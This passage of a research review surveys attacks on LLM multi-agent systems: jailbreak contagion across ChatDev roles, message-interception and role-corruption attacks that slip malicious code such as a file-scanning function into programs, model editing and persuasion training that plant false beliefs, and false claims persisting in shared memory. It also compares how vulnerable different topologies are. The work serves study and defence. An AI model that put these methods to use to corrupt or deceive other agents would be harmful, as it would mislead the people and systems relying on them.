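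The technology chief and the programmer are the closest comparison, because both take part in coding. The no-refusal rate was 68.06% for the technology chief and 6.94% for the programmer, compared with 73.61% when the coding phase was corrupted. The gap between the two roles may reflect rank, or it may reflect earlier access to the request, since the technology chief also takes part in the design phase, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadows in the Code*.

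### What is left of the domino effect

Tian and colleagues describe the domino effect as a chain reaction in which one agent's jailbreak leads to a collective one. In their account, the other agents gradually take on malicious values, and harmful tasks break down into subtasks that look less harmful. These processes differ because an agent that completes a harmless-looking subtask may contribute to the harm without any change in its own behavior.

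The study's best evidence for contagion comes from tests in which only one role was hostile. When that role was the product chief, 15 of the 72 questions still led to fully harmful answers. When it was the reviewer, none did, which suggests that the company refused all these questions as long as its chiefs were not hostile. If the 15 answers needed work from the technology chief or the programmer, the product chief must have changed what those agents did.

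However, the researchers did not score each agent separately, so some of the answers may have come from the product chief. The 80.56% no-refusal rate is weaker evidence, because a corrupted chief's willingness to answer could alone count as success.

Wang and colleagues, from Renmin University and Ant Group, give another reason to suspect that shared exposure accounted for much of the harmful behavior. They had users ask for software with hidden malicious behavior, while all the agents kept their original roles. The attack succeeded in 93% of cases in ChatDev and 71% in AgentVerse, a framework that recruits agents to suit the task, but only 45% in MetaGPT. ChatDev and AgentVerse show the user's request to agents throughout the system, while MetaGPT shows it only to the first agent. The researchers think this explains MetaGPT's lower rate, although the frameworks differ in other ways.

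A later experiment, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), removed the shared exposure. An attacker misled a worker agent, which reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' findings. The aggregator never saw the attack or the original source. Across five aggregators from three labs, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of the 757 cases where the attack had fooled the worker. When the researchers gave the aggregators the source, the aggregators stopped repeating the errors, though the workers were still wrong as often as before.

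This is clear evidence that one agent can change another's output, but it is an easy case because the aggregator had no reason to doubt the report and nothing to check it against. Getting a clean agent to abandon its refusals, as in the domino effect, is harder.

### Harmless requests reverse the order

Two later studies attacked ChatDev while its users asked for ordinary software. The attackers tried to slip something malicious into the finished program.

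In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025), the attacker intercepted the messages of one agent at a time and tried to add a hidden function that scans the user's files. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. Across three sets of programming tasks, the attack never succeeded when it targeted the product chief or the chief executive. It succeeded in 45.4% to 55.9% of cases when it targeted the technology chief and in 60.1% to 69.3% when it targeted the programmer. This order is nearly the reverse of the one in *Evil Geniuses*.

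Wang and colleagues got a similar result by corrupting the agents' roles. Their tests used GPT-4o-mini and combined 40 ordinary software requests with 12 malicious behaviors. In ChatDev, corrupting only the design agents almost never succeeded, while corrupting only the testing agents worked best. In MetaGPT and AgentVerse, coding was the most dangerous single phase to corrupt.

The reversal probably happens because the early agents have nothing to refuse in a harmless request. The attacker instead has to keep the malicious code in the program until the end. A malicious idea from ChatDev's design phase can easily get lost, since only agreed solutions move on to the next phase. An agent that handles the code late can add the malicious part directly.

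Corrupting every agent was not the most effective attack in any of the three frameworks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents hesitated between the user's task and the secret one, and compare this with the late refusals in PsySafe. They did not test this explanation, but the result counts against the simple theory that more hostile agents produce more harm.

Early agents can matter more than later ones even when the request is harmless. The interception attack in MetaGPT succeeded through every role it targeted, but on two of the three task sets it worked less well through the Engineer (75.7% and 80.4%) than through the earlier roles (90.4% to 99.2%). The paper attributes MetaGPT's weakness to its straight chain of agents, which has no mechanism for monitoring or correction.

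Ordinary mistakes can also do more damage when they start early. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, a 2024 study led from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent at a time introduce subtle errors. In a programming test, MetaGPT solved 22.0% of problems with a faulty Product Manager and 26.8% with a faulty Engineer. CAMEL solved 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the agent following them was. A program built to the wrong requirements fails even if the rest of the work is good, whereas a hidden function does harm only if it is still there when that work is finished.

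Huang and colleagues conclude that agents assigning tasks matter more. However, the differences are small, and in MetaGPT the agent that assigns tasks also works earlier.

### Separating rank from place

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Michigan State University, has the same problem. It found that attacks inserted at the planner, which divides up the work, succeeded more often than attacks inserted at the executor, which carries it out. But the planner both gives the orders and acts first, so either could explain the difference.

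An agent's position can matter a great deal even when all agents have equal rank. In one test in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, three agents discussed biology questions in a fixed speaking order, with none in charge. When the agents ran on AutoGen, the attacker got the wrong answer it wanted in 43.9% of cases through the second speaker and 95.3% through the third. A fault early in a chain of agents can also reduce accuracy. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) inserted a fault at the first stage of a chain in which each later agent saw only the previous agent's output. Depending on the model, the chain kept between 23% and 67% of the accuracy it had without the fault.

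To separate rank from speaking position, an experimenter could give two agents the same model, tools and task, and independently vary which agent has the senior title, which speaks first, and which is corrupted. Comparing a corrupted senior agent with a corrupted junior one in the same position would show the effect of rank. Comparing agents with the same title in different positions would show the effect of order. Since the type of request seems to reverse the order, the experiment should include both harmful and harmless requests.

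An agent's title and its actual powers also need separate tests, because a manager that can reject work has power beyond its title. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* shows one way to do this, using paired runs that change one link of authority and keep the roles, prompts, tools, models and data the same.

Some studies have isolated the effect of an agent's title. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) from Chung-Ang University in South Korea had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. In one experiment they kept the conversation identical and changed only the second speaker's label. With GPT-4o, on one set of texts, a second speaker labeled as an ordinary member of the public initially agreed with the first 91.3% of the time, compared with 53.8% for one labeled "judge". The researchers conclude that agents with authority influence a discussion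 mainly by holding their position while the others remain flexible. If so, a hostile senior agent might be dangerous because it is hard to correct, even if the other agents are not especially obedient.

Other results also suggest that agents pay limited attention to a speaker's authority. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time on average, whether it came from a casual remark by a few colleagues or an order from executives. Harm can also spread up a hierarchy. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studied orchestrators, agents that consult subordinate agents and decide what to do. The risk spread in 28.6% of tasks in which at least one subordinate gave an unsafe response.

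The most direct test of whether rank makes agents comply with harmful requests found a small effect. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) paired agents in roles such as principal and teacher, and had either the senior or the junior agent make the request. Across six models, compliance was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points higher when the senior agent asked. For GPT-5, it rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. These agents had no hostile roles and no power to assign work, so the results are not directly comparable with those from Evil Geniuses. Still, an effect this small could explain very little of the gap between ChatDev's product chief and its programmer, which probably depends much more on which agent received the harmful request first.

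## False beliefs that spread by persuasion and stay in memory

An agent with no hostile instructions can mislead others if it holds a false belief and argues for it well. Ju and colleagues built such an agent in 2024. After three rounds of group chat, the unaltered agents gave its false answers to between 38% and 51% of the questions from the study's main set of facts. Agents that took no part in the chats but read the saved conversations later gave the false answers about as often.

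The models in that study were small and easily persuaded. In experiments from 2026, newer models also accepted many false claims from a single liar, but some resisted far better than others. How long a claim lasts seems to depend partly on whether agents keep its original wording or retell it in their own words.

### Training an agent to persuade, then changing a fact

In the study's scenario, a platform hosts agents from many developers in one chatroom. The platform writes every system prompt, so an attacker can influence a submitted agent only by altering its model beforehand.

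The first alteration makes the agent persuasive. The researchers had the model answer the same questions twice, once at length with supporting evidence and once briefly, and trained it to prefer the long answers. This stage teaches the model to back up whatever answer it gives, but does not teach it anything false.

The second alteration changes a belief, using a published editing technique to rewrite the part of the model that links a subject to a fact. For example, the edited model gives football as the sport of Kenny Lofton, a baseball player. When the subject comes up in conversation, the agent states the false fact and invents evidence for it.

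In each chat, five agents took turns discussing the subject of one false fact, and the altered agent spoke first. The researchers took 1,000 facts each from CounterFact and zsRE, two collections that pair true answers with false ones. They also had GPT-4 write "toxic" versions with insulting or harmful answers, such as that Lofton is a beggar. Not all of these are toxic. One changes the official language of the Philippines from English to Tagalog, which isn't insulting and is close to the truth.

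The alterations would be hard to notice with an ordinary ability test. The models' average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by less than half a percentage point. This comparison means little for one of the three models, Gemma 7B, which scored only 13.71% before any alteration. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many of Gemma's answers were probably misread during scoring.

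### What invented evidence adds

Before running the chats, the researchers tested how single, unaltered models respond to a false claim in their prompt. Without the claim, Vicuna 7B gave the false CounterFact answer 1.50% of the time. The rate rose to 47.70% when the prompt only asserted the claim, 87.10% when it added evidence that the model had invented, and 95.30% when GPT-4 wrote the evidence.

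Invented evidence increased acceptance of false claims most in Vicuna. For LLaMA 3 8B, evidence the model invented itself raised acceptance from 75.70% to 90.60%. Gemma accepted 96.00% of the claims without evidence, so evidence could add at most four percentage points. On the zsRE dataset, LLaMA 3 accepted slightly fewer claims with evidence (85.90%) than without it (87.40%). The researchers did not test a prompt of the same length without evidence, so some of Vicuna's increase may come from reading more text about the false answer.

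The scoring may overstate acceptance too. When the prompt asserted a false CounterFact claim, LLaMA 3 gave the true answer in 37.80% of cases and the false one in 75.70%. These rates add up to more than 100%, so the researchers must have counted some replies as both. A reply that repeated the claim to dispute it might have counted as acceptance.

Later work suggests that true evidence can also spread false beliefs. In *Lying with Truths* (2026), attacking agents post only true fragments, chosen to suggest a false conclusion. The attack succeeded in up to 74.4% of cases against proprietary models. Models specialized for reasoning were more susceptible than ordinary ones, perhaps because they are more inclined to connect the fragments.

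### From one agent to the rest of the chat

The table gives the share of questions that agents answered with the false fact after three rounds. The scores for benign agents exclude the altered agent.

| Model | CounterFact: altered agent | CounterFact: benign agents | CounterFact: benign agents, no persuasion training | Toxic CounterFact: altered agent | Toxic CounterFact: benign agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
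| Vicuna 7B | 62.70% | 42.25% | 23.13% | 24.70% | 15.33% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 79.50% | 38.43% | 36.00% | 36.90% | 15.18% |
| Gemma 7B | 61.70% | 50.85% | 47.28% | 24.50% | 17.98% |

Persuasion training nearly doubled the spread of false facts among Vicuna agents but added only 2.43 percentage points for LLaMA 3 and 3.57 for Gemma. This fits the single-model tests, in which evidence swayed Vicuna most. The other two models usually accepted the false fact once another agent stated it.

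The benign agents' share of false answers rose gradually with each additional round of chat, for both ordinary and toxic facts. The share was 28.75% in a group of ten Vicuna agents, compared with 45.80% when a single benign agent chatted with the altered one. The effect of speaking order varied by model. When the altered agent spoke last, Vicuna and Gemma agents were misled less, while LLaMA 3 agents were misled more.

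The benign agents may also have talked the altered agent out of some of its errors. Vicuna's altered agent gave the false answer 98.60% of the time when questioned alone but only 62.70% after the chat. When the researchers reworded the question, the benign agents gave the false answer less often, with the rate falling from 42.25% to 26.65% for Vicuna and from 50.85% to 28.68% for Gemma. Many of these agents may have picked up a phrase from the chat rather than a belief they could apply more widely.

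The researchers attribute the lower spread of toxic facts to the models' safety training. The table suggests that much of this resistance came from the altered agent. After the chats, Vicuna's altered agent gave the toxic answer only 24.70% of the time, so the benign agents probably heard it less often. They gave toxic answers 62% as often as the altered agent did, close to the 67% ratio for ordinary false facts.

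### What remains in stored conversations

Many agents save their conversations and search them later. In retrieval-augmented generation, an agent finds stored passages that resemble a new question and reads them before answering. To test whether false facts survive this way, Ju and colleagues cut each chat into 15 pieces, one for each agent in each round. They pooled the pieces from 1,000 chats, with only one chat about each false fact. They then questioned an unaltered agent that could search this store but had no other record of the chats.

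When the models read only the best-matching piece, Vicuna gave the false CounterFact answer 27.00% of the time, LLaMA 3 40.40% and Gemma 38.50%. With ten pieces, the rates were 40.50%, 40.40% and 50.70%, almost the same as in the live chats. Toxic facts persisted less, at 3.80% for Vicuna, 17.20% for LLaMA 3 and 20.80% for Gemma with ten pieces.

Ju and colleagues call this the second step in a chain of spread. But the store also contains the altered agent's messages, so a later reader may be getting the false fact directly from that agent. An experiment that stored only the benign agents' messages would show whether they also pass on the false fact. If they did, a memory safeguard such as AgentSafe could not protect later readers by blocking only the attacker's messages.

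### Why claims fade when agents retell them

In a group chat, everyone reads the attacker's exact words. In the simulated towns of *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024), agents instead talk in pairs, and each has a private memory. One agent asks a question, such as which restaurant in town serves lobster. Its partner searches its own memory for the closest match and answers from that, and the first agent stores the reply. A single attacker starts with false answers containing extra text that makes them easy for a memory search to find.

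The researchers, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found that these false answers become less misleading as agents pass them on. They call this "toxicity disappearing", using "toxicity" to mean the power to mislead, though most of the claims are harmless town trivia. To measure this, they had Llama 3 8B retell a claim repeatedly, each time from the previous version. Over six steps, they recorded how closely the text matched the question, which determines whether a search will find it, and how often it led to the wrong answer. They did the same for a correct statement and an irrelevant one for comparison.

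At the first step, the attacker's claim matched the question better than the correct statement did. At the second, it matched worse than the correct statement but better than the irrelevant one, and from the third onward it matched worse than even the irrelevant one. The extra text had disappeared in the retelling. The claim also became less misleading after the first step, but it remained more misleading than the irrelevant statement through all six steps. Agents became unlikely to find the retold claim, though it could still mislead an agent that did.

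In the towns, the researchers measured the highest share of test answers that matched the attacker's within 150 rounds. In a town of 20 agents where anyone could meet anyone, this was 69.47%. It was 20.69% when the agents formed a line and 19.99% when they formed a star, with several lines meeting at a central agent. These figures overstate the attacker's success because uninformed agents sometimes guessed the false answer. Without an attacker, the rates were 16.84%, 13.32% and 14.38% respectively, so the attacker added about 53 percentage points in the open town and only six or seven in the others.

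The false answers stopped becoming more common in the line and star after about 40 rounds, which suggests fading more than slow travel. The effect of town size is weaker evidence of fading. In open towns, the rate fell from 97.33% with six agents to 32.25% with 100, but an attacker that talks to one agent at a time would reach a smaller share of a large town even if nothing faded. Adding text that made agents copy the claim word for word raised the rate in the 100-agent town to 85.18%, which supports the researchers' explanation.

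### Newer models and a shared web

A shared, searchable store can keep a false claim in its original form for every agent to find. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the University of Edinburgh, combined such a store with private memories. In each group of six agents, one "fabricator" argued for a false claim and published articles about it on a simulated web. The other five could search this web, exchange messages and keep summaries of what they had learned. Each agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it.

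The table shows how often those five accepted a claim, on average across three topologies, for six of the ten models tested.

| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

These agents had a harder task than those in the 2024 study. The claims were about invented things, so the models had no correct answer to recall, and no article on the web contradicted the fabricator. Accepting a plausible claim is understandable under those conditions, but the Qwen models accepted 82.4% of the claims that the researchers had designed to be impossible, which is harder to excuse.

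To test persistence, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator after five rounds but kept its articles and the other agents' memories. Over the next five rounds, acceptance at each level of plausibility changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points. They ran this test only on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the result may not hold for GPT-5.5 or the Claude models. The test also can't show whether the memories or the articles mattered more, since both remained.

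Without any correction, acceptance of the false claim was 84.4%. Articles refuting it lowered acceptance to 57.1%, and a correction sent directly to every agent lowered it to 27.8%. A general reminder to think independently, given from the start, lowered it only to 79.7%.

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) returns to facts that models often know, including some from CounterFact. The study comes from the University of Illinois Chicago and has the clean comparison groups that the 2024 study lacks. Ten agents discussed a question for 16 rounds, and after each round the researchers privately asked every benign agent for its answer. Without an attacker, 0.6% of benign agents ended with the false answer. With one attacker, the share was 44.8%, averaged over six models and three sets of questions. The attacker only posted messages, and its model was not altered, so the 2024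 method may matter more for getting past a platform's controls than for persuading other agents.

The private questions also showed influence that was not visible in the chat. With three attackers present, benign agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When the researchers asked the same agents for their own view rather than an answer based on the discussion, the agents kept 86.4% of their false answers.

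A model that answered correctly before a discussion could still be persuaded to give a false answer. Tencent's Hy3-preview and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% of the CounterFact questions correctly beforehand. After a discussion with three attackers, Hy3-preview gave the false answer to 25% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B did so for 80%.

Whether such an error lasts may depend on how an agent stores it. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Zhejiang University, exposed an agent to a group that agreed on a wrong answer. The researchers then tested the agent either immediately or later, when it had only a summary of the conversation. They counted the questions it had answered correctly on its own but now got wrong.

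This share was lower with the summary than immediately for 12 of the 13 models, so summaries usually weakened the false belief. It fell from 27.42% to 2.96% for GPT-5, but seldom by as much for other models. It fell from 15.45% to 11.34% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 66.98% to 47.65% for Qwen3-235B. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, for which it rose from 61.69% to 85.13%.

The study's results for groups whose members played persuasive roles are less reliable. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5 with a summary got 39.33% of all answers wrong but changed only 1.67% of its previously correct answers. These figures cannot both be right, because GPT-5 got only 17.63% of the questions wrong on its own.

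### When a false belief does little damage

All these experiments measure how agents answer questions. A false belief may matter less when agents have a task to complete and can check the result. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave one of three coders on a programming team a false belief about something it needed to know for the task. For example, the coder might believe that Python's function for removing duplicates from a list is "distinct" instead of "set". The team also had a manager and an agent that ran the finished code.

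The false belief barely changed the teams' scores on the programming tests. Teams running on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.46% without it and between 70.98% and 71.71% with it, depending on how the researchers had planted it. Teams running on LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 30.73% without it and between 28.85% and 31.22% with it. The teams often solved the problem without using the disputed function, but their performance collapsed when the researchers planted too many false beliefs at once.

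These models were about as small as those in the 2024 study, so greater ability does not explain the difference. The coder with the false belief had no training in persuasion, and two other coders still had correct information about the function. Programming problems also usually have several solutions, unlike a question about Kenny Lofton's sport, which has one right answer.

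## How the pattern of connections changes the damage

The topology of a group affects how quickly a false claim reaches the other agents and how many honest agents can correct it. Studies disagree about which topology is safest. Chains did best in one study, teams with a judge or leader did best in another, and in a third the safest topology depended on the task. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where the corrupted agent is placed and what the other agents can see.

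### Five ways to connect six agents

Researchers draw a topology as a communication graph, with a dot for each agent and a line between any two agents that can exchange messages. If messages go only one way, the line is an arrow. A message crosses one line per step, so the graph shows how many steps a message needs to reach every agent.

| Topology | How six agents connect | Connections | Steps to reach everyone from the best-placed agent | Steps from the worst-placed agent |
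|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent talks to the one before it and the one after it | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Cycle | A chain whose two ends also talk to each other | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Binary tree | The top agent talks to two agents, which talk to three more between them | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Star | A central agent talks to five others, which do not talk to one another | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Complete graph | Every agent talks to every other | 15 | 1 | 1 |

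These are minimum numbers. A false claim gets past the first step only if the agents that hear it repeat it.

### How NetSafe works

In NetSafe, Yu and colleagues had six agents answer questions alone and then revise over nine more rounds. With each answer, an agent gave its reasons and wrote a short summary for its own memory. Before revising, it read its own answer and summary and the latest answers and reasons from the agents it was connected to. The benign agents had instructions to consider every view and to change their answer if another agent's reasoning was valid.

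The researchers tested three kinds of attack:

- In a misinformation attack, the attacker receives a wrong answer, presents it as its own and argues against anyone who disagrees. The questions were 153 true statements that the agents had to judge true or false, 127 multiple-choice questions about common sense, and 113 mathematics problems.
- In a bias attack, the attacker defends a stereotype that the other agents should reject. There were 103 of these.
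- In a harmful-content attack, the attackers have PsySafe's malicious traits and respond to dangerous requests from AdvBench, an existing collection.

The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, except in the harmful-content attack, for which the researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was easier to jailbreak.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether three measures calculated from the graphs alone could predict the damage. Efficiency is the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the number of steps between them. A chain of six agents has five pairs one step apart, four pairs two steps apart and so on, so its efficiency is (5 + 4/2 + 3/3 + 2/4 + 1/5) / 15 = 0.58. Eigenvector centrality is high when the attacker is connected to many well-connected agents. Attack path vulnerability is the share of shortest routes between agents that expose a message to the attacker.

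Centrality had a strong negative correlation with the benign agents' final accuracy on both the factual statements and the common-sense questions (−0.90 for each), which is what one would expect if central attackers do more damage. For mathematics the correlation was 0.10, so centrality predicted almost nothing there. The researchers, however, conclude that only attack path vulnerability was of some use, because the correlation for centrality was negative.

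NetSafe's "star" appears to have a central agent connected to five others that also form a ring, making ten connections in all. That arrangement matches the reported efficiency of 0.833, whereas a plain star of six agents has an efficiency of 0.667.

### The fall from 95.03% to 66.80%

NetSafe's best-known result comes from this star with a ring, where one attacker at the center argued that true statements were false. Over three runs, the five benign agents' average accuracy fell from 95.03% in the first round to 66.80% in the tenth, or from about 145 to about 102 correct judgments out of 153 per agent. The paper's abstract describes this as a 29.7% decrease, which is relative to the starting accuracy and equals a fall of 28.2 percentage points.

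Almost all of it was due to the attacker. In the same topology without one, accuracy went from 93.57% to 92.92%.

Some of the lost answers may be less serious than they seem. In one published example, from a complete graph with two attackers, the agents had to judge the statement that energy cannot be created or destroyed. A benign agent changed its answer to "false" because the statement left out that energy can change form. The agent still had the physics right but had accepted an unreasonably strict reading of the question.

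The table compares final accuracy with and without attackers and gives the difference in percentage points.

| Topology | Facts, one attacker | Facts, two attackers | Common sense, one attacker | Mathematics, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9.5 | 12.3 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Cycle | 13.7 | 20.1 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Binary tree | 17.6 | 29.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Star with ring | 26.1 | 35.9 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
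| Complete graph | 13.1 | 35.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected groups are more vulnerable to misinformation. The chain's results support this, but with one attacker the complete graph, which has the most connections, lost only half as much accuracy on the facts as the star with a ring.

In both the star with a ring and the complete graph, the attacker talks directly to all five benign agents. The complete graph only adds connections between benign agents, so each one hears from four other benign agents instead of two. The extra contact probably accounts for the complete graph's smaller loss. With two attackers, this protection almost disappeared.

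The attacker's position could also distort the comparison, because the attacker sat at the end of the chain, the top of the tree and the center of the star. But moving it made little difference on the common-sense questions. In the star with a ring, final accuracy was 53.54% with the attacker at the center and 55.46% with it on the edge. In the chain, it was 65.35% with the attacker at the end and 67.50% with it one place further in.

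Topology mattered much less for mathematics, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation for itself. The model mattered more than the topology or the type of question. When the agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, accuracy on factual questions fell from 76.23% to 9.43% in the star with a ring and from 77.96% to 28.57% in the chain. Even in the chain, the safest topology, Haiku agents did far worse than GPT-4o-mini agents did in the most dangerous one.

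### Bias and openly harmful content

GPT-4o-mini agents almost completely resisted the bias attack. With one attacker, the benign agents' final accuracy was at least 99.8% in every topology. In the complete graph, the attacker's own accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8%, so the benign agents sometimes persuaded it. Yu and colleagues call this "aggregation safety", where the agents' individual safety training together makes the group safe.

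The test was easy, though, because the stereotypes were sweeping claims, such as that all men are terrible communicators, which a single exception disproves. Even so, the accuracy of agents running on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 96.22% to 69.27% in the chain and to 70.30% in the complete graph. Resistance therefore seems to depend on the model rather than being a general property of groups.

To test harmful content, the researchers put five attackers and one benign agent in a complete graph. On a scale from 0 to 1, a moderation tool gave the attackers' messages an average toxicity of 0.920 and the benign agent's messages 0.097. A test with only one benign agent can't show that a group resists jointly. The agent was also only told to take part in a discussion, and nobody asked it directly for dangerous material. In a published example, it talks vaguely about collaboration and ethics while the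 others offer instructions for a bomb. Such a reply has low toxicity, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if it had to act on the others' messages.

### Whether larger groups are safer

Yu and colleagues also added benign agents to groups with one attacker and concluded that larger groups are barely safer and sometimes less safe. They report that, in the star network, accuracy on the facts fell from 75.03% to 74.88% and then to 71.1% as the group grew.

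The star's reported starting accuracy, 75.03%, looks like a mistake, because in the main results that is the tree's accuracy and the star's is 66.80%. The tree's reported starting accuracy, 78.17%, likewise matches the cycle's result. Starting from 66.80%, the star rose to 74.88% with seven benign agents and fell to 71.1% with nine. Starting from 75.03%, the tree rose to 83.94% and then fell to 82.57%. If these are the right starting points, adding benign agents helped in both topologies, although nine helped less than seven.

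In *Who's the Mole?* (2025), agents without a leader discussed programming problems while one of them secretly sabotaged the work. Accuracy fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six, and it also fell with more rounds of discussion. Larger teams may find it harder to agree on a program, so the attacker may not have caused the whole decline.

In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026), several agents solve the same subtask and a manager combines their answers. Adding agents slightly reduced the attacker's success, while adding malicious agents increased it. If a malicious agent handles a subtask alone, the manager can't compare its answer with any others.

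The number of agents therefore seems to matter less than what the extra agents do. They can help if they answer the same question independently, but less so if they join a discussion the attacker is already steering.

### Linear, flat and hierarchical teams

In their study of faulty agents, Huang and colleagues compared existing frameworks instead of abstract graphs. They made agents faulty in two ways. In one, a language model rewrites an agent's role so that the agent keeps its job but makes subtle errors. In the other, a program intercepts an unchanged agent's messages and puts errors into about a fifth of the lines or sentences. Altering messages gives more control over the error rate. GPT-3.5 agents with rewritten roles, told to put errors into 20% of their lines of code, did so in only 1.56% on average.

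The teams worked on 164 programming problems, 50 mathematics questions with hidden traps, 100 translations that required common sense, and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers. All scores ran from 0 to 100. The researchers tested two frameworks for each of three structures:

- In a linear team, each agent passes its work on to the next. They used MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, which has an analyst, a coder and a tester.
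- In a flat team, the agents talk back and forth as equals. They used CAMEL and SPP, in which one model plays several experts.
- In a hierarchical team, some agents discuss the task and a higher-level agent oversees them. They used AgentVerse and MAD, in which two agents debate and a judge decides.

The table shows how many points each structure lost with one faulty agent.

| Structure | GPT-3.5, rewritten role | GPT-3.5, altered messages | GPT-4o, rewritten role | GPT-4o, altered messages | Average |
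|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.38 | 17.35 | 37.10 | 23.04 | 23.72 |
| Flat | 10.44 | 14.12 | 10.60 | 7.01 | 10.54 |
| Hierarchical | 6.43 | 4.88 | 6.96 | 3.78 | 5.51 |

Hierarchical teams lost the least in every column, but the averages exaggerate their advantage. Faulty agents lowered scores most on programming, by an average of 22.56 points. Programming makes up two of the five results behind each linear and flat average but only two of the eight behind each hierarchical one, because Self-collaboration and SPP were tested only on programming.

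On programming tasks alone, with GPT-3.5 and altered messages, linear teams lost about 29 points, flat teams 32 and hierarchical teams 16. Of the two hierarchical frameworks, MAD lost 8.5 points and AgentVerse lost 23.2, the same as the linear framework MetaGPT. The type of structure therefore explains only part of the result.

Huang and colleagues attribute the strength of hierarchical teams to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. MAD's judge, for example, sees answers from both an honest debater and the faulty one. MetaGPT's tester receives code from a single Engineer, so it has no other version to compare. If this explanation is right, a linear team should become much safer once it has a good way to correct errors.

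In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) found that a malicious instruction lowered the scores of linear teams running on 27-billion-parameter models by up to 53.7 points on 164 programming problems. When an extra agent was added at the end to fix the code, the loss was 0.6 points, although the team was still linear.

Errors can improve a team's work if they prompt an agent to check it. In one example from Huang and colleagues, an injected error appeared just below a real one. The second CAMEL agent noticed only the injected error and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both. With GPT-3.5, altered messages improved MAD's score on comparing chatbot answers by up to 12.1%.

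Huang and colleagues also ran a small test with stars and complete graphs, and the results seem to contradict NetSafe's. Four agents worked on the 50 mathematics questions. The star scored 36 without a faulty agent and 30 or 28 with one, depending on the method. The complete graph scored 28 without one and 20 or 16 with one. The star did better, but each question is worth two points, so it lost three or four questions and the complete graph lost four or six. The researchers do not say whether the faulty agent was the leader or a worker. A leader can compare a faulty worker's answer with those of the other two workers, but no agent can check a faulty leader this way, and NetSafe's situation is closer to that of a faulty leader.

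### When the user makes the harmful request

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the MATS research program and the University of Oxford, tests a different danger, in which all the agents are benign but the user asks them to do something harmful. In its star, a central agent divides the request among four specialists. The specialists work in a fixed order in its chain, and in its mesh they hand work to one another freely, much as in a complete graph. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed.

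| Tasks | One agent alone | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Writing code | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Using a desktop computer | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The star was the most dangerous of the three topologies for browser tasks and the safest for the other two types of task. There were only 44 desktop tasks, so the differences there are small. The star completed four, the mesh six and the chain seven.

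The paper attributes the differences to what each agent can see. In the star, a browser specialist may receive only an instruction to click a button or fill in a field, which looks harmless on its own. In the mesh, every agent sees the full request and can refuse it. In the coding chain, one agent designs the program and later agents write, review and test it. By the time a harmful request reaches them, it looks like an ordinary specification. This chain refused only 8.1% of harmful requests at the planning stage, compared with 84.4% for a single agent.

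These results measure whether groups refuse harmful requests rather than contagion, but they show that one agent can pass a task to another without the information that would reveal the task's purpose. This problem did not arise in NetSafe, where every agent knew the full question.

Topology had much less effect on GPT-5.4, a newer model. Its agents completed at most 3.0% of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of the harmful coding tasks in any of the three topologies. On desktop tasks, they completed 6.8% in the star and the mesh and 11.4% in the chain, the same as a single agent.

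### Why no topology is always safest

Connections between agents can spread corrections as well as errors. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Jilin University, measured both effects in groups of six GPT-3.5 agents answering MMLU questions.

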